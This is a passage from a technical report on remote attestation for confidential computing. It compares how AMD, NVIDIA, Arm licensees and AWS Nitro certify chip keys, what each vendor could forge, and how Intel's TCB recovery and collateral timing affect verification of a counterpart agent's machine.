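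AMD's certificate service accepts about 537 million combinations of version numbers for a Milan chip (128 × 128 × 128 × 256), so AMD could hardly have recorded a public key for every combination on each chip at the factory. It also could not calculate one version's public key from another's, because each private key comes from a series of hashes. To issue a certificate, the service has to calculate the private key for the requested version and then derive the public key from it. That requires either the chip's secret or a value close enough to the top of the hash chain to reach every version the service certifies.

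The service runs on hardware security modules, which are devices built to use keys without releasing them, so AMD's staff may never see a chip's private key. AMD's systems can still calculate the private key in B's chip, though it is secret from B's company and from A.

### A shared key for a cloud company

In 2022 AMD introduced the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) for cloud companies that want to hide which chip signed a quote. AMD derives the key from a seed it keeps, rather than from a secret in the chip. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), each seed is 256 bits long and belongs to one cloud company and one product generation.

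The cloud company asks the Key Distribution Service for a VLEK for a particular chip and set of firmware versions. The service calculates what AMD calls a hash stick from the seed and the versions, and encrypts it with a transport key derived from a secret unique to that chip, which is further evidence that AMD holds chip secrets. The cloud company, which never sees the VLEK, loads the encrypted hash stick into the machine, where the Secure Processor decrypts it and can then sign quotes with the VLEK.

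A different intermediate key signs the VLEK's certificate, but the chain ends at the same AMD Root Key. The certificate names the cloud company but not the chip. However, the quote has a field for the chip identifier, which the host must blank separately to keep the machine anonymous.

AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* states that quotes carry a VCEK signature on Dedicated Hosts, where one customer has a physical server to itself, and a VLEK signature on servers that customers share.

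For A, a VLEK has one advantage over a VCEK. A VCEK certificate does not show who has the chip, so B's company might have it on a workbench with probes attached. A VLEK certificate with AWS's name shows that AWS asked AMD for a key for that machine, so the machine is much more likely to be in an AWS data centre and out of B's physical reach.

The drawback of a VLEK is that all machines of the same product generation and firmware versions in a cloud company's fleet sign with the same one. A could not save B's device key and check later that it was dealing with the same chip. A leak would also do more damage, because someone who extracted the VLEK from one machine could sign quotes as any of them. Someone who had already extracted the secret of one enrolled chip could probably obtain the VLEK by decrypting the hash stick meant for that chip.

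### What AMD controls

AMD has the same four controls as Intel, but it seems to hold more device secrets. It has no equivalent of the platform keys that Intel promises to discard after indirect registration, because the VCEK always comes from the fused secret. AMD could therefore sign as any SEV-SNP chip it has sold and claim any firmware version, even one the owner has not installed. It could also use a VLEK seed to sign as any machine in an enrolled cloud company's fleet.

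A would also find an AMD forgery harder to notice than an Intel one, because a forged Intel quote would contain a new attestation key, while an AMD quote has no such extra key. If AMD calculated B's VCEK and signed a false quote with it, the signature would be valid, and the chip identifier and the certificate's public key would match those from an earlier deal on the same firmware.

AMD also approves the firmware, so it could, like Intel, sign a dishonest version for B's company to install.

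AMD has somewhat less influence than Intel over which machines verifiers accept, because it lets A's company set the minimum firmware versions. But AMD could still shut out an honest machine by revoking a certificate or declining to issue one, unless A or B had already saved a copy.

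## NVIDIA: GPU certificates and online verification

An Intel or AMD quote shows A which program B's virtual machine loaded. But if B is an AI agent, the model that reads A's data and chooses B's actions runs mainly on another chip, a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many calculations in parallel. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the GPU has to hold its code and data unencrypted in its own memory while it works, and that both reach it over a connection the host can tap. With an ordinary GPU, B's company could read A's data or alter the model's answers without changing the virtual machine that A had checked.

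NVIDIA first offered protection against this on the H100, a Hopper GPU, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. In confidential mode the GPU reserves a protected region of its memory, and a hardware firewall keeps the host out. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine agrees on keys with the GPU, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the protection reduced throughput by 1 to 7.5 per cent when NVIDIA ran a large language model on Blackwell hardware.

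The GPU does not encrypt its protected memory, whereas Intel and AMD processors encrypt the memory of a protected virtual machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that the GPU's memory is inside the same package as its cores, and that NVIDIA's design assumes nobody will open the package to probe it.

### The GPU's key and its certificates

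NVIDIA burns a unique device key into each GPU's fuses at manufacture. The GPU does not sign quotes with this key. It combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, then uses the device key to sign a certificate for it. The full chain has five certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What its key signs |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | The Model certificate |
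| Model | NVIDIA's driver | The Provisioner certificate |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's driver | The Device Identity certificate |
| Device Identity | The GPU | The Attestation certificate |
| Attestation | The GPU | Quotes |

The verifier uses its own copy of the root for the same reason as with AMD.

NVIDIA's design resembles the change that Buhren, Jacob and colleagues wanted AMD to make, because the attestation key depends on the firmware's contents. Intel and AMD keep chip secrets because their services have to calculate a new device key whenever the firmware version rises. An NVIDIA GPU can derive and certify a new attestation key by itself after an update, so NVIDIA needs only the public half of the device key, and only once.

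It is less clear whether NVIDIA keeps the private half anyway. In its post announcing the H100's protection, NVIDIA wrote that it burns the private key into the fuses and retains the public key to issue the certificate. Its Blackwell post added that the private key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. Neither post explains whether the chip or the factory's equipment generates the key, or whether anyone destroys copies. If the factory generates it, a copy exists outside the chip at least briefly. A therefore has some reason to think that NVIDIA keeps no private keys, but no explicit promise.

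NVIDIA has published more detail about the switches that connect GPUs in its large racks. *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes a similar hierarchy for the security chips in those switches. A central service stores the root key, NVIDIA keeps the intermediate key at its headquarters, and each factory has several provisioning authorities that certify devices. If NVIDIA organises GPU certificates the same way, someone who stole a provisioning authority's key from one factory could certify fake GPUs without access to the root key. NVIDIA could then revoke that authority's certificate, but every genuine GPU it had certified would also fail verification.

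### Checking a GPU's quote

The driver in B's virtual machine passes A's nonce to the GPU. The GPU returns a quote that includes the nonce, and B sends the quote to A with the certificates. The verifier checks the signatures from the device certificate up to the stored root, then asks NVIDIA whether each certificate is still valid.

The verifier checks the status of each certificate through the standard Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In the example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the signed answer is valid for 24 hours, compared with 30 days for Intel's collateral, so a revocation can take effect quickly. The verifier can also include its own nonce, which stops anyone from replaying an answer recorded before the revocation.

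Checking for revocation matters more for NVIDIA than it would for AMD, whose device certificates expire after seven years. In a sample result in Intel's (2026) guide to GPU attestation, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. Without revocation, a leaked device key would in effect remain valid for ever.

With live answers, NVIDIA can also see which GPU somebody is checking, because each request identifies a certificate. It could in principle tell A that B's GPU is revoked while telling everyone else that it is good, which a published list would not allow. B's company could expose this only if A showed it the signed answer.

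Next the verifier uses the Attestation certificate to check the signature on the quote. The quote contains 64 records, each with a hash of some part of the GPU's firmware or configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware a GPU loads at startup. For each of these two versions, the verifier downloads a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), a signed file listing the hashes that NVIDIA considers good. The RIMs have their own certificate chain, which ends in a separate root that the verifier also stores. Verification fails if any hash in the quote differs from the permitted values.

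A match shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA released, but that firmware may be old. The IETF working group's wiki shows that in April 2025 NVIDIA's service still offered a manifest for driver 535.104.05, from the same series as the driver NVIDIA launched the feature with in 2023. As with AMD, A's company should set its own minimum versions. It should also refuse a GPU if the quote shows that it is in the developers' mode, which relaxes some protections so that programmers can measure performance.

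The 64 records contain hashes of NVIDIA's own components, and none covers the AI model that B runs on the GPU. Measured code in the virtual machine therefore has to check the model file, as it can check the agreed program.

### Local verification and NVIDIA's service

NVIDIA offers a verification program that can run inside the virtual machine using the GPU, and an online alternative called the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NRAS checks the GPU's quote and certificates and returns a signed verdict. When it covers several GPUs, the verdict gives one overall result and details for each GPU, including the nonce, the firmware versions and the status of each certificate chain.

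If B's virtual machine runs the local verifier, A has to trust a result that B's machine produced. That is reasonable only if A has checked the virtual machine's quote and found the verifier in the measured image, so A relies on Intel or AMD for what it knows about the GPU. A's company could instead run the verifier on its own computers, using the quote and certificates that B sends, so that it relies on nobody else to run the checks. In both cases A depends on NVIDIA's root key, OCSP answers and manifests.

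With NRAS, A also trusts NVIDIA to run the checks honestly and to protect the key that signs verdicts. Anyone who stole that key could sign a passing verdict for any GPU without tampering with the GPU certificates.

Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, can check the CPU and GPU together. It verifies the TDX quote itself, sends the GPU's evidence to NRAS, and includes NVIDIA's signed verdict in its own. If NRAS is down, Intel's service issues no verdict. Intel now also offers a local GPU verifier to reduce this dependence, but the verifier still needs manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

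NVIDIA lets customers without an enterprise licence use its attestation services and software only to develop a confidential computing service. Customers need a licence before including these services or software in a paid service. Intel warns that NRAS is not guaranteed to be available for requests without a customer's access key, and that NVIDIA may slow these requests down.

### Verification without a network connection

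NVIDIA's local verification runs the checks locally but still depends on network services, even though NVIDIA presents it as the option for machines cut off from outside networks. One user with an H200 Hopper GPU in an isolated TDX machine found that the local verifier failed because its OCSP request timed out, and then realised that it also needed the manifest service.

Manifests are easy to store in advance, since each describes one fixed release and its signature protects it from tampering. NVIDIA's service does not specify how long a copy may be kept, so according to the IETF wiki each client has to apply its own rule. Certificate status is harder to store because the answers expire. If they typically last a day, as in NVIDIA's example, an isolated machine needs new answers delivered every day, or its operator has to accept expired ones. NVIDIA warns that local verification may use stale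 revocation data.

A and B can mostly avoid the problem because A's verifier can contact NVIDIA from A's own network, so B's server needs a connection to A but not to NVIDIA. The problem returns if A requires B's virtual machine to check the GPU before sending the GPU anything. The agreed program would then have to accept A's verdict instead of checking the GPU locally.

### Why the processor must be sound as well

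NVIDIA's protection requires a protected virtual machine on the CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, and recommends SEV-SNP. The virtual machine contains the driver, configures the GPU, holds the keys for its traffic with the GPU, and collects the GPU's evidence.

A GPU's quote proves that a genuine GPU answered A's nonce, but not that B's agent is using that GPU, because B's company could own a second one. If the driver requests the quote over its encrypted session with the GPU, the virtual machine knows the quote came from that GPU. A can rely on this only if the virtual machine's own quote shows that it runs an honest driver and honest code to collect the evidence. TEE.fail, a 2025 study of attacks on TEEs, showed that an attacker can pass off another computer's GPU attestation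 as their own.

On newer hardware, the processor does more of this work. Blackwell GPUs can exchange data with a protected virtual machine without passing it through shared memory, if the processor supports the same standards. Gu, Stephen and colleagues describe how a trusted component on the processor's side checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision. That should make the link harder to fake, but it leaves A even more dependent on the processor's vendor.

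The deal therefore depends on both Intel and NVIDIA, and NVIDIA does not act as a check on Intel. If Intel forged a quote for B's virtual machine, B's company could run its own software in place of the agreed program, connect it to a genuine NVIDIA GPU, and read everything A sent. If NVIDIA certified a fake GPU, a virtual machine running the agreed program on a sound Intel processor would send A's data to it and accept whatever results it returned. A serious flaw at either company could have the same effect as dishonesty.

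Outsiders cannot easily judge how sound NVIDIA's part is, because most of the firmware is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues had to work out much of the design by intercepting messages between the driver and an H100. They scanned about 4.2 million control register fields that the host can reach and found that the firewall hid almost all of them. But 1,042 still returned non-zero values, and they asked NVIDIA to explain what those fields do. They also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the surrounding information readable. A hostile host could change some of that information and so might reorder, repeat or drop commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

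### Several GPUs and whole racks

Large models need more than one GPU, so the links between GPUs also need protection. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it, and up to eight Blackwell GPUs can serve one protected virtual machine. A would need a valid quote from each GPU, and both NRAS and Intel's service accept up to eight quotes per request.

NVIDIA also sells whole racks, such as the GB200 NVL, in which separate switch units connect GPUs in different servers. The switches can attest too. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, their signing keys are in security chips or protected parts of larger chips, only the component that signs with a key can access it, and the certificates lead to an NVIDIA authority. One of these security chips, the external root of trust, cannot use certificates from anyone but NVIDIA, according to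 NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026), so a buyer cannot install an independent anchor for it.

The certificates for a newer rack system, called VR NVL in NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* (presumably for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell), chain to a root for platform identities. A's verifier may therefore need another anchor for the switches, though it would still come from NVIDIA. A switch's quote shows which firmware the switch runs, but not whether the GPUs or the virtual machine are protected, so A would need it in addition to their quotes.

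### What NVIDIA controls

NVIDIA certainly holds three of the four controls. It decides which device keys belong to genuine GPUs, and it approves the firmware, since a GPU starts only code that NVIDIA has signed. If NVIDIA approved malicious firmware and published a manifest with matching hashes, a real GPU running that firmware would pass verification. Chinese regulators have questioned NVIDIA about possible back doors and kill switches in its chips, and NVIDIA denies having put any there. NVIDIA also controls status information more directly than the other two vendors, because most verifiers check each certificate's status with NVIDIA, and many rely on NRAS for the whole verification.

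It is uncertain whether NVIDIA also controls device secrets. If it kept copies of the private keys, it could sign as any GPU it has sold. If it kept only the public keys, it would have to certify a new key to impersonate B's GPU, which A could notice if it had saved the old one. Saving the old key would not help A detect dishonest firmware on B's own GPU, because that GPU would still use its real device key.

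## Arm: a design licensed to others who hold the keys

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each certify the keys in chips they sell under their own names. Arm mostly licenses designs, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA all make server processors based on them. The company that makes the chip decides how it gets its keys. If B's company ran its agent on one of these processors, trusting Arm would not determine which root A's verifier should install, because Arm might not hold any key in the chain.

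### Realms and the monitor

Arm's TEE design is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which runs protected virtual machines called realms. Mordaunt (2026), in *Confidential Computing on Arm*, explains that the processor divides memory among four "worlds". The hypervisor runs in the Normal world and realms run in the Realm world. A table records which world owns each page of physical memory, and the processor checks it on every access. Only the most privileged firmware, which runs in its own world, can change the table. A hypervisor that tries to read a realm's page gets an error. It can still refuse to run the realm, so CCA, like SEV-SNP, does not guarantee availability.

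A second piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, creates realms and keeps them separate. *CAEC* (2025), a design for sharing memory between realms, relies on this separation being enforced entirely by checks in the monitor's code, which a firmware update can extend or relax. Intel's TDX Module does a similar job, so Arm differs from Intel here in degree. Still, anyone who can approve a new monitor for B's chip can remove the protection between realms. The open-source project Trusted Firmware publishes a reference version of the monitor that outsiders can read, but a chip maker may ship a modified one.

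### A token in two parts

Arm's name for a quote is a token. Frost, Fossati and Mandyam (2026), in *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token*, describe its format in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF. It is not an IETF standard, and its details may change. The token has a platform part, which describes the chip and its firmware, and a realm part, which describes the virtual machine. In the reference design, B's server produces them as follows:

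1. As the server starts, its bootloader hashes each firmware component, including the monitor, and sends the hashes to an isolated security subsystem.
2. The subsystem derives a key pair called the Realm Attestation Key (RAK) and passes it to the monitor over a protected channel.
3. The monitor hashes the RAK's public half and asks the subsystem for a platform token that contains this hash. The subsystem signs the token with the CCA Platform Attestation Key (CPAK), which is Arm's version of the device key.
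4. When A's nonce arrives, the monitor writes the realm token. This contains the nonce, the measurement of the realm's initial memory, four registers that software in the realm can add to later, and the RAK's public half. The monitor signs it with the RAK and sends both tokens.

The platform token has a nonce field too, and the monitor uses it to tie the two parts together:

nonce in the platform token = hash(RAK public key in the realm token)

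A's verifier checks the CPAK's signature on the platform token, then this equation, then the RAK's signature on the realm token. If the verifier skipped the equation, B's company could attach a genuine platform token to a realm token it had signed with its own key.

The arrangement resembles Intel's, where the PCK certifies the quoting enclave's attestation key, and has the same weak point. A's nonce appears only in the realm part, while the platform part may date from when the server started. Someone who extracted the RAK from a faulty monitor could therefore reuse the genuine platform token and sign any realm measurement without the CPAK. Frost and colleagues also allow a "direct" version, in which the monitor hashes the realm's details and the security subsystem signs that hash with the CPAK. This leaves no second key to steal, but the subsystem has to sign every quote.

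The platform token also shows whether the chip is in its normal secured state or open to debugging. Its settings field can show how well the chip protects its memory, from no encryption up to protection against replay of old contents. A would care about memory protection if B's company kept the server on its own premises. But each implementer chooses its own layout for the settings field, so A cannot interpret it without the implementer's documentation.

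### Where the platform key comes from

Intel and AMD can calculate their chips' device keys because of how they derive them. Frost and colleagues leave the method for Arm chips open, writing that the derivation of the CPAK is "implementation-specific". One licensee could keep a copy of every chip's secret, as AMD does, while another could let each chip generate its own key and record only the public half. Both would produce tokens in the same format, and A could not tell from a token which method the maker had used.

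*CCX* (2026), a design for running SGX programs on Arm chips, assumes a CPAK that the platform provider issues and fixes permanently in the hardware, for example in fuses. Such a key would bring back the problem AMD had before SEV-SNP, when a key stolen through a firmware bug stayed valid after the firmware was updated. A licensee can avoid this by deriving the key from the firmware versions, as AMD now does, but the token format doesn't require it.

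The reference design also has no certificate for the CPAK, so the verifier has to get the public key from what Frost and colleagues call an "authorized Endorser". A licensee may instead give each CPAK a certificate that chains to a root, as the other vendors do, provided it changes a label in the token so that verifiers know which system is in use.

### What a verifier needs from each chip maker

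*A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes a common format for the endorser to send reference values for the firmware and public keys for individual chips. Two identifiers in the platform token link these records to B's server. The 32-byte Implementation ID identifies the kind of platform, and the maker attaches the firmware reference values to it. The Instance ID identifies one chip's CPAK. A's verifier reads both from the token and uses them to look up the key that should have signed the token.

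The draft standardises the format of the records but doesn't settle who publishes them. That could be the chip maker, the company that assembled the server, or somebody they both appoint. For every chip maker whose processors B might use, A's company would need:

- an anchor for the endorser, or the root certificate if the maker certifies its CPAKs
- the public CPAK of B's particular chip, unless the token comes with a certificate for it
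- the firmware reference values for that Implementation ID
- the maker's explanation of its settings field
- notice of any CPAK that the endorser has revoked.

Two processors with the same Arm core but different makers would need two separate sets.

Control of the firmware may also be divided between the chip's manufacturer and the manufacturer of the device built around it. Deshpande and Fossati provide for a separate group of firmware keys in the chip for each. The token identifies the signer of each firmware component, so A's verifier can accept any component from a signer it knows instead of checking every hash. This saves work with each update, but A's verifier would also accept a malicious version if the signer approved it.

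A token may include the web address of a service that will verify it. Frost and colleagues warn users of such services to rely only on ones they have already chosen, because an attacker could put any address in the token.

### Chips and clouds in late 2026

At least two server processors included CCA by late 2026. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that Cobalt 200, the processor it designed for its Azure cloud, implements the architecture. Microsoft (2026) opened an early preview of Cobalt 200 virtual machines in June. In November, *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud* (Nori, 2026) described their performance gains for ordinary cloud work and for AI agents. A virtual machine on a chip with CCA can be a realm only if the cloud operator runs the monitor and lets customers create realms. It is unclear whether Azure customers could do that.

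NVIDIA is an Arm licensee too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*, NVIDIA's Vera processor includes CCA, which its predecessor Grace lacked, and can give a realm direct access to a GPU. GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces full production for Vera CPU shipping later this year* reported in 2026 that Vera was in full production. However, NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations Addendum* lists Linux changes for CCA on Vera that the standard kernel did not yet include, and Mordaunt said in July that the wider software effort was still under way.

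Researchers had trouble getting this hardware. *CCX* (May 2026) was developed without a CCA chip, and therefore without a valid CPAK, so it implements attestation between programs on one machine and only sketches remote attestation. *RealmEye* (August 2026), a tool for inspecting realms, still describes commercial CCA hardware as unavailable and points to OpenCCA, a project that imitates CCA on cheap boards with older Arm processors. That description is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's June preview, unless the preview offered no realms or "unavailable" meant that researchers could not buy and control the hardware themselves.

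Google had not moved its confidential virtual machines to Arm. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November that every configuration Google supports runs on AMD or Intel processors, and that Google's first AI accelerator with confidential computing uses AMD host processors. TechRadar suggests that Google preferred a system it had already audited. A simpler reason may be that Axion, unveiled in 2024, has the same Neoverse V2 cores as Grace.

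Neither Microsoft nor NVIDIA seems to have announced who endorses the CPAKs in its chips. Presumably each does so itself. NVIDIA's confidential computing documentation now covers its processors as well as its GPUs, and NVIDIA already runs the services it would need to endorse them. If NVIDIA does endorse Vera, a server with Vera processors and NVIDIA GPUs would leave A exposed to one chip vendor instead of two.

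Arm itself may become a key holder. Awad's *Announcing Arm AGI CPU* introduces the first processor Arm has sold as a finished product in more than 35 years, with Meta as its main customer. The processor uses Neoverse V3 cores, from the same generation as Cobalt 200, so it could plausibly support CCA. Arm would then have to choose how to make CPAKs and find an endorser, as its licensees do.

### AWS Nitro: the cloud operator as its own vendor

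In most of the arrangements so far, a vendor certifies the chip in a cloud server and a separate operator runs the server. Amazon's cloud company AWS does both for Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that a customer creates from part of a rented server. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* names the Nitro Hypervisor, AWS's own software, as the root of trust. The hypervisor measures the enclave and produces the quote, which can also contain hashes that identify the rented server and its access role. With these hashes, A could check that it is dealing with a particular server of B's.

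The quote's certificate chain ends in a root with a 30-year lifetime, which AWS runs on its own certificate service. The maker of the server's processor signs nothing in the chain. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* shows that ordinary virtual machines, as well as enclaves, can get the same kind of quote under the same root.

AWS tells verifiers to turn off revocation-list checks when they validate the certificate chain. It partly makes up for this by having the certificate for the key that signs a quote expire three hours after it is issued, so a stolen signing key would soon be useless. A stolen intermediate key would be a bigger problem, because the verifier would have no revocation list to check.

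A Nitro quote gives A good evidence that B has not swapped the agreed program, because B's company rents the server and cannot open the machine or sign with AWS's keys. The quote gives A no protection against AWS, which could change its own hypervisor or sign a false quote directly. If B ran on an AMD processor in AWS's cloud instead, AWS would need a flaw in the chip, a physical attack or AMD's help to deceive A. Relying on Nitro may be acceptable if AWS has no interest in the deal, but not if Amazon runs one of the two agents.

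Other cloud companies have the same arrangement. Huawei Cloud's hypervisor produces the quotes for its QingTian enclaves, and the company certifies them with its own root (Huawei Cloud, 2025). Microsoft would be in a similar position with Cobalt 200 if it endorses the CPAKs, because it designs the chip and runs the only cloud that offers it. Outsiders could look for mistakes in the published CCA design and the open monitor code, but they could not confirm that Microsoft's chips and firmware follow that design.

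### The four controls compared

The table compares the vendors on the four controls that determine how far a vendor could deceive A, and on whether each could sign as an existing chip. The last column covers the makers of CCA processors, such as Microsoft and NVIDIA (with Vera).

| Control | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA (GPUs) | Arm licensee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device certificates | Yes, under one root for SGX and TDX | Yes, under one root per product generation | Yes | Probably, but the endorser is unknown |
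| Device secrets | Yes, except platform keys that it promises to delete | Yes, and the seeds for cloud companies' shared keys | Unknown | Unknown, because Arm leaves the method to the licensee |
| Firmware approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, possibly shared with the server's maker |
| Status information | Yes, through revocation lists and tables of acceptable versions | Yes for revocation, but customers set minimum versions | Yes, through live certificate checks and lists of good hashes | Unknown |
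| Could it sign as an existing chip? | Yes for some chips | Yes for any SEV-SNP chip | Unknown | Unknown |

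## TCB recovery: restoring trust after a flaw is patched

Intel and AMD keep finding security flaws in the firmware that protects their TEEs. A fix for B's server helps A only if A can check that B's company installed it, since a dishonest company might leave the flaw in place and exploit it. In TCB recovery, a vendor issues a fix and lets verifiers tell patched machines from unpatched ones. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists five recoveries, numbered 17 to 21, between February 2024 and February 2026.

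On Intel machines a recovery goes roughly like this:

1. An outside researcher or an Intel employee reports a flaw. Intel generally keeps it secret until a fix is ready.
2. Intel releases the fix, usually as new microcode or a new TDX Module. Server makers build microcode into updates for the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine.
3. Intel raises the security version number of the repaired component. While the new microcode is running, the processor refuses to load microcode with a lower number.
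4. If the microcode changed, the machine derives a new device key from the new number, and Intel certifies it. A new TDX Module leaves the device key as it was, and A learns the module's version from the quote.
5. Intel publishes new collateral, in which machines without the fix have a worse status.
6. Operators install the fix.
7. Verifiers switch to the new collateral, which raises the minimum they accept.

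Until A's company takes the last step, its verifier goes on accepting unpatched machines.

The work in step 6 varies. Some hypervisors can replace the TDX Module while virtual machines keep running, but others need a restart. An operating system can load some microcode fixes for SGX by itself, but it must shut down every enclave first. Other fixes count in attestation only after the operator installs a new BIOS.

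### What the status values mean

The verifier finds the row of Intel's table that fits B's machine and reads the status there. Intel defines seven values:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has every fix that the collateral enforces |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The machine is patched, but the protected program may need its own defences |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The machine is patched, but its settings may leave a weakness open |
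| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above |
| OutOfDate | The machine lacks a fix |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The machine lacks a fix and may also need different settings |
| Revoked | The machine is not trustworthy |

A fully patched machine can therefore have a status other than UpToDate. Intel says in its technical notes on SGX attestation that the most common reason is hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core. Several past flaws let one of those programs spy on the other. If B's operator leaves hyper-threading on, the status may be ConfigurationNeeded.

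SWHardeningNeeded is harder to act on, because Intel's collateral does not show whether the program has the defences it needs. Company A can check this itself, because it has read the agreed program and knows its hash. A customer who had not seen the code would have to rely on someone else's assessment.

Intel lets the verifier's owner make the final decision on whether to trust a machine. A company might accept the risk of trusting an OutOfDate machine if the missing fix concerned a very minor flaw.

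### Early and standard collateral

Intel normally provides new collateral on the day it discloses the flaws to verifiers that request "early" collateral. Verifiers that request "standard" collateral, or don't specify either, get the same data 12 months later.

| Recovery | Early collateral | Standard collateral (default) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
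| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Suppose B's server has a fourth-generation Xeon Scalable processor with every fix up to recovery 19. Recovery 20 required new microcode in a BIOS update and version 1.5.16 of the TDX Module. If B's company installed neither, a verifier using early collateral would classify the server as outdated from 12 August 2025. A verifier using the default collateral would do so only from 12 August 2026, a year after Intel published advisories on the flaws.

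A and B could therefore judge the same quote differently. Suppose they made their deal in January 2026. B's company might test its own quote with the default collateral, get a good status and send the quote to A. A's verifier, using early collateral, would rate the quote OutOfDate and reject it. Both verifiers would be working correctly, with collateral that Intel had signed. If A's company had also used the default, A would have sent its data to a machine with flaws that had been public for five months.

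Intel's own products can differ in the same way. According to Intel's *Platform TCB*, Intel Trust Authority applies each new recovery as soon as Intel publishes it. If A uses that service and B runs a local verifier on the default setting, B will apply the recovery up to a year after A.

A fourth-generation Xeon server needs TDX Module 1.5.24 to satisfy Recovery 21. The recovery is still in its 12-month gap, so a verifier on the default setting will accept an older module until 10 February 2027.

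Intel has also announced a recovery beyond number 21, without giving its number or date. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in Xeon 6 processors with TDX that could expose information, and wrote that "a TCB recovery is planned". In a separate advisory that day, Intel (2026) disclosed more serious flaws in the TDX Module, which affect version 1.5.28 and earlier on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon servers. A server with version 1.5.24 meets the requirements of recovery 21 but still has those flaws. Even with early collateral, UpToDate means only that the machine has the fixes Intel has begun to enforce. A's company has to read the advisories to learn about other fixes.

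### Agreeing on an evaluation number

Every set of collateral contains an evaluation number, which Intel raises with each recovery. Since 2025, verifiers have been able to request collateral by this number. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by the moderator Scott_R_Intel, explains that several recoveries can fall within one 12-month gap, and that an operator may have patched its machines to a level between the early and the standard one. In June 2026, for instance, standard collateral was at 19 and early collateral at 21, so a verifier that wanted to check against recovery 20 had to request it by number.

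The companies can prevent the disagreement by naming the number in their agreement. If they name 21, both verifiers will use the same table and reach the same status for any quote. The companies also need to agree on which statuses to accept, since one might tolerate ConfigurationNeeded and the other might not.

A fixed number works only for a limited time, because Intel's service supplies data only for the numbers from the current default up to the newest and returns an error for older ones. Number 20 will become unavailable on 10 February 2027, when the default moves to 21, and copies of its data already downloaded expire within 30 days. A longer agreement could instead contain a rule, such as "the newest number that Intel published at least 30 days ago". Intel publishes a signed list of the numbers with the date of each recovery, so both companies can apply the rule without consulting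 each other.

A's verifier should also check the number inside the collateral it receives. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025) points out that Intel keeps several signed versions of the collateral valid at once. If B's host supplied the collateral along with the quote, it could pick the oldest version still in force. Before Intel published the signed list of numbers in April 2025, a verifier that relied only on Intel's root key could not tell that a newer version existed.

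### Mistakes in Intel's data and software

An error in the collateral can cause correctly patched machines to be rejected. Intel's early collateral for recovery 19, published in May 2025, was stricter than Intel had intended. For one flaw, the operating system could have loaded the necessary microcode, but the collateral gave the best status only to machines that had it in a new BIOS. Machines patched correctly through the operating system were therefore rated as if they were unpatched.

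*Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a notice by the moderator Scott_R_Intel, described the error as "over-enforcing" and scheduled a correction for 8 August, nearly three months after it occurred. The correction covered three groups of processors, with the others to follow. Operators also had to obtain new PCK certificates, and anyone with a collateral cache had to refresh it. The error affected only verifiers that requested early collateral or number 19, so it caused trouble for customers who wanted the strictest checks but not for those using the default.

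A second fault could make a verifier too lenient. Intel's collateral lists the security advisories behind a poor status, and a company can write a policy that accepts outdated machines unless a particular advisory appears. Intel's verification library sometimes left advisories about the TDX Module off this list. The status was still correct, so policies based on it were safe, but a policy based on the advisories could have accepted a machine it should have refused. Intel fixed the library in version 1.24, released in late 2025. In August 2026 it published a security advisory, apparently about the same fault, that covers versions 1.14 to 1.23 (Intel, 2026).

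### When Intel stops servicing a chip

Recovery depends on Intel continuing to look for flaws, which it does for a limited time. Each processor has two cutoff dates. At the first, the end of servicing updates, Intel stops supplying fixes to the general market but may offer extended servicing for a fee. At the second, the end of servicing lifetime, Intel stops assessing the chip for vulnerabilities and supplies no more updates.

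Neither date changes attestation results immediately. Intel explains on its forum that the next recovery after each date adds a note to the chip's collateral. Once the second note appears, no machine with that chip can get a good status, however well it has been maintained.

The notes appear first in early collateral. A verifier on the default setting would presumably see them a year later, so it could accept a chip that Intel had stopped examining well over a year before. If B's company planned to use one server for many years, it would help the companies to look up both dates before signing. A could still accept the chip afterwards, but would then be relying on firmware that Intel no longer checked.

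### AMD and the Fabricked flaw

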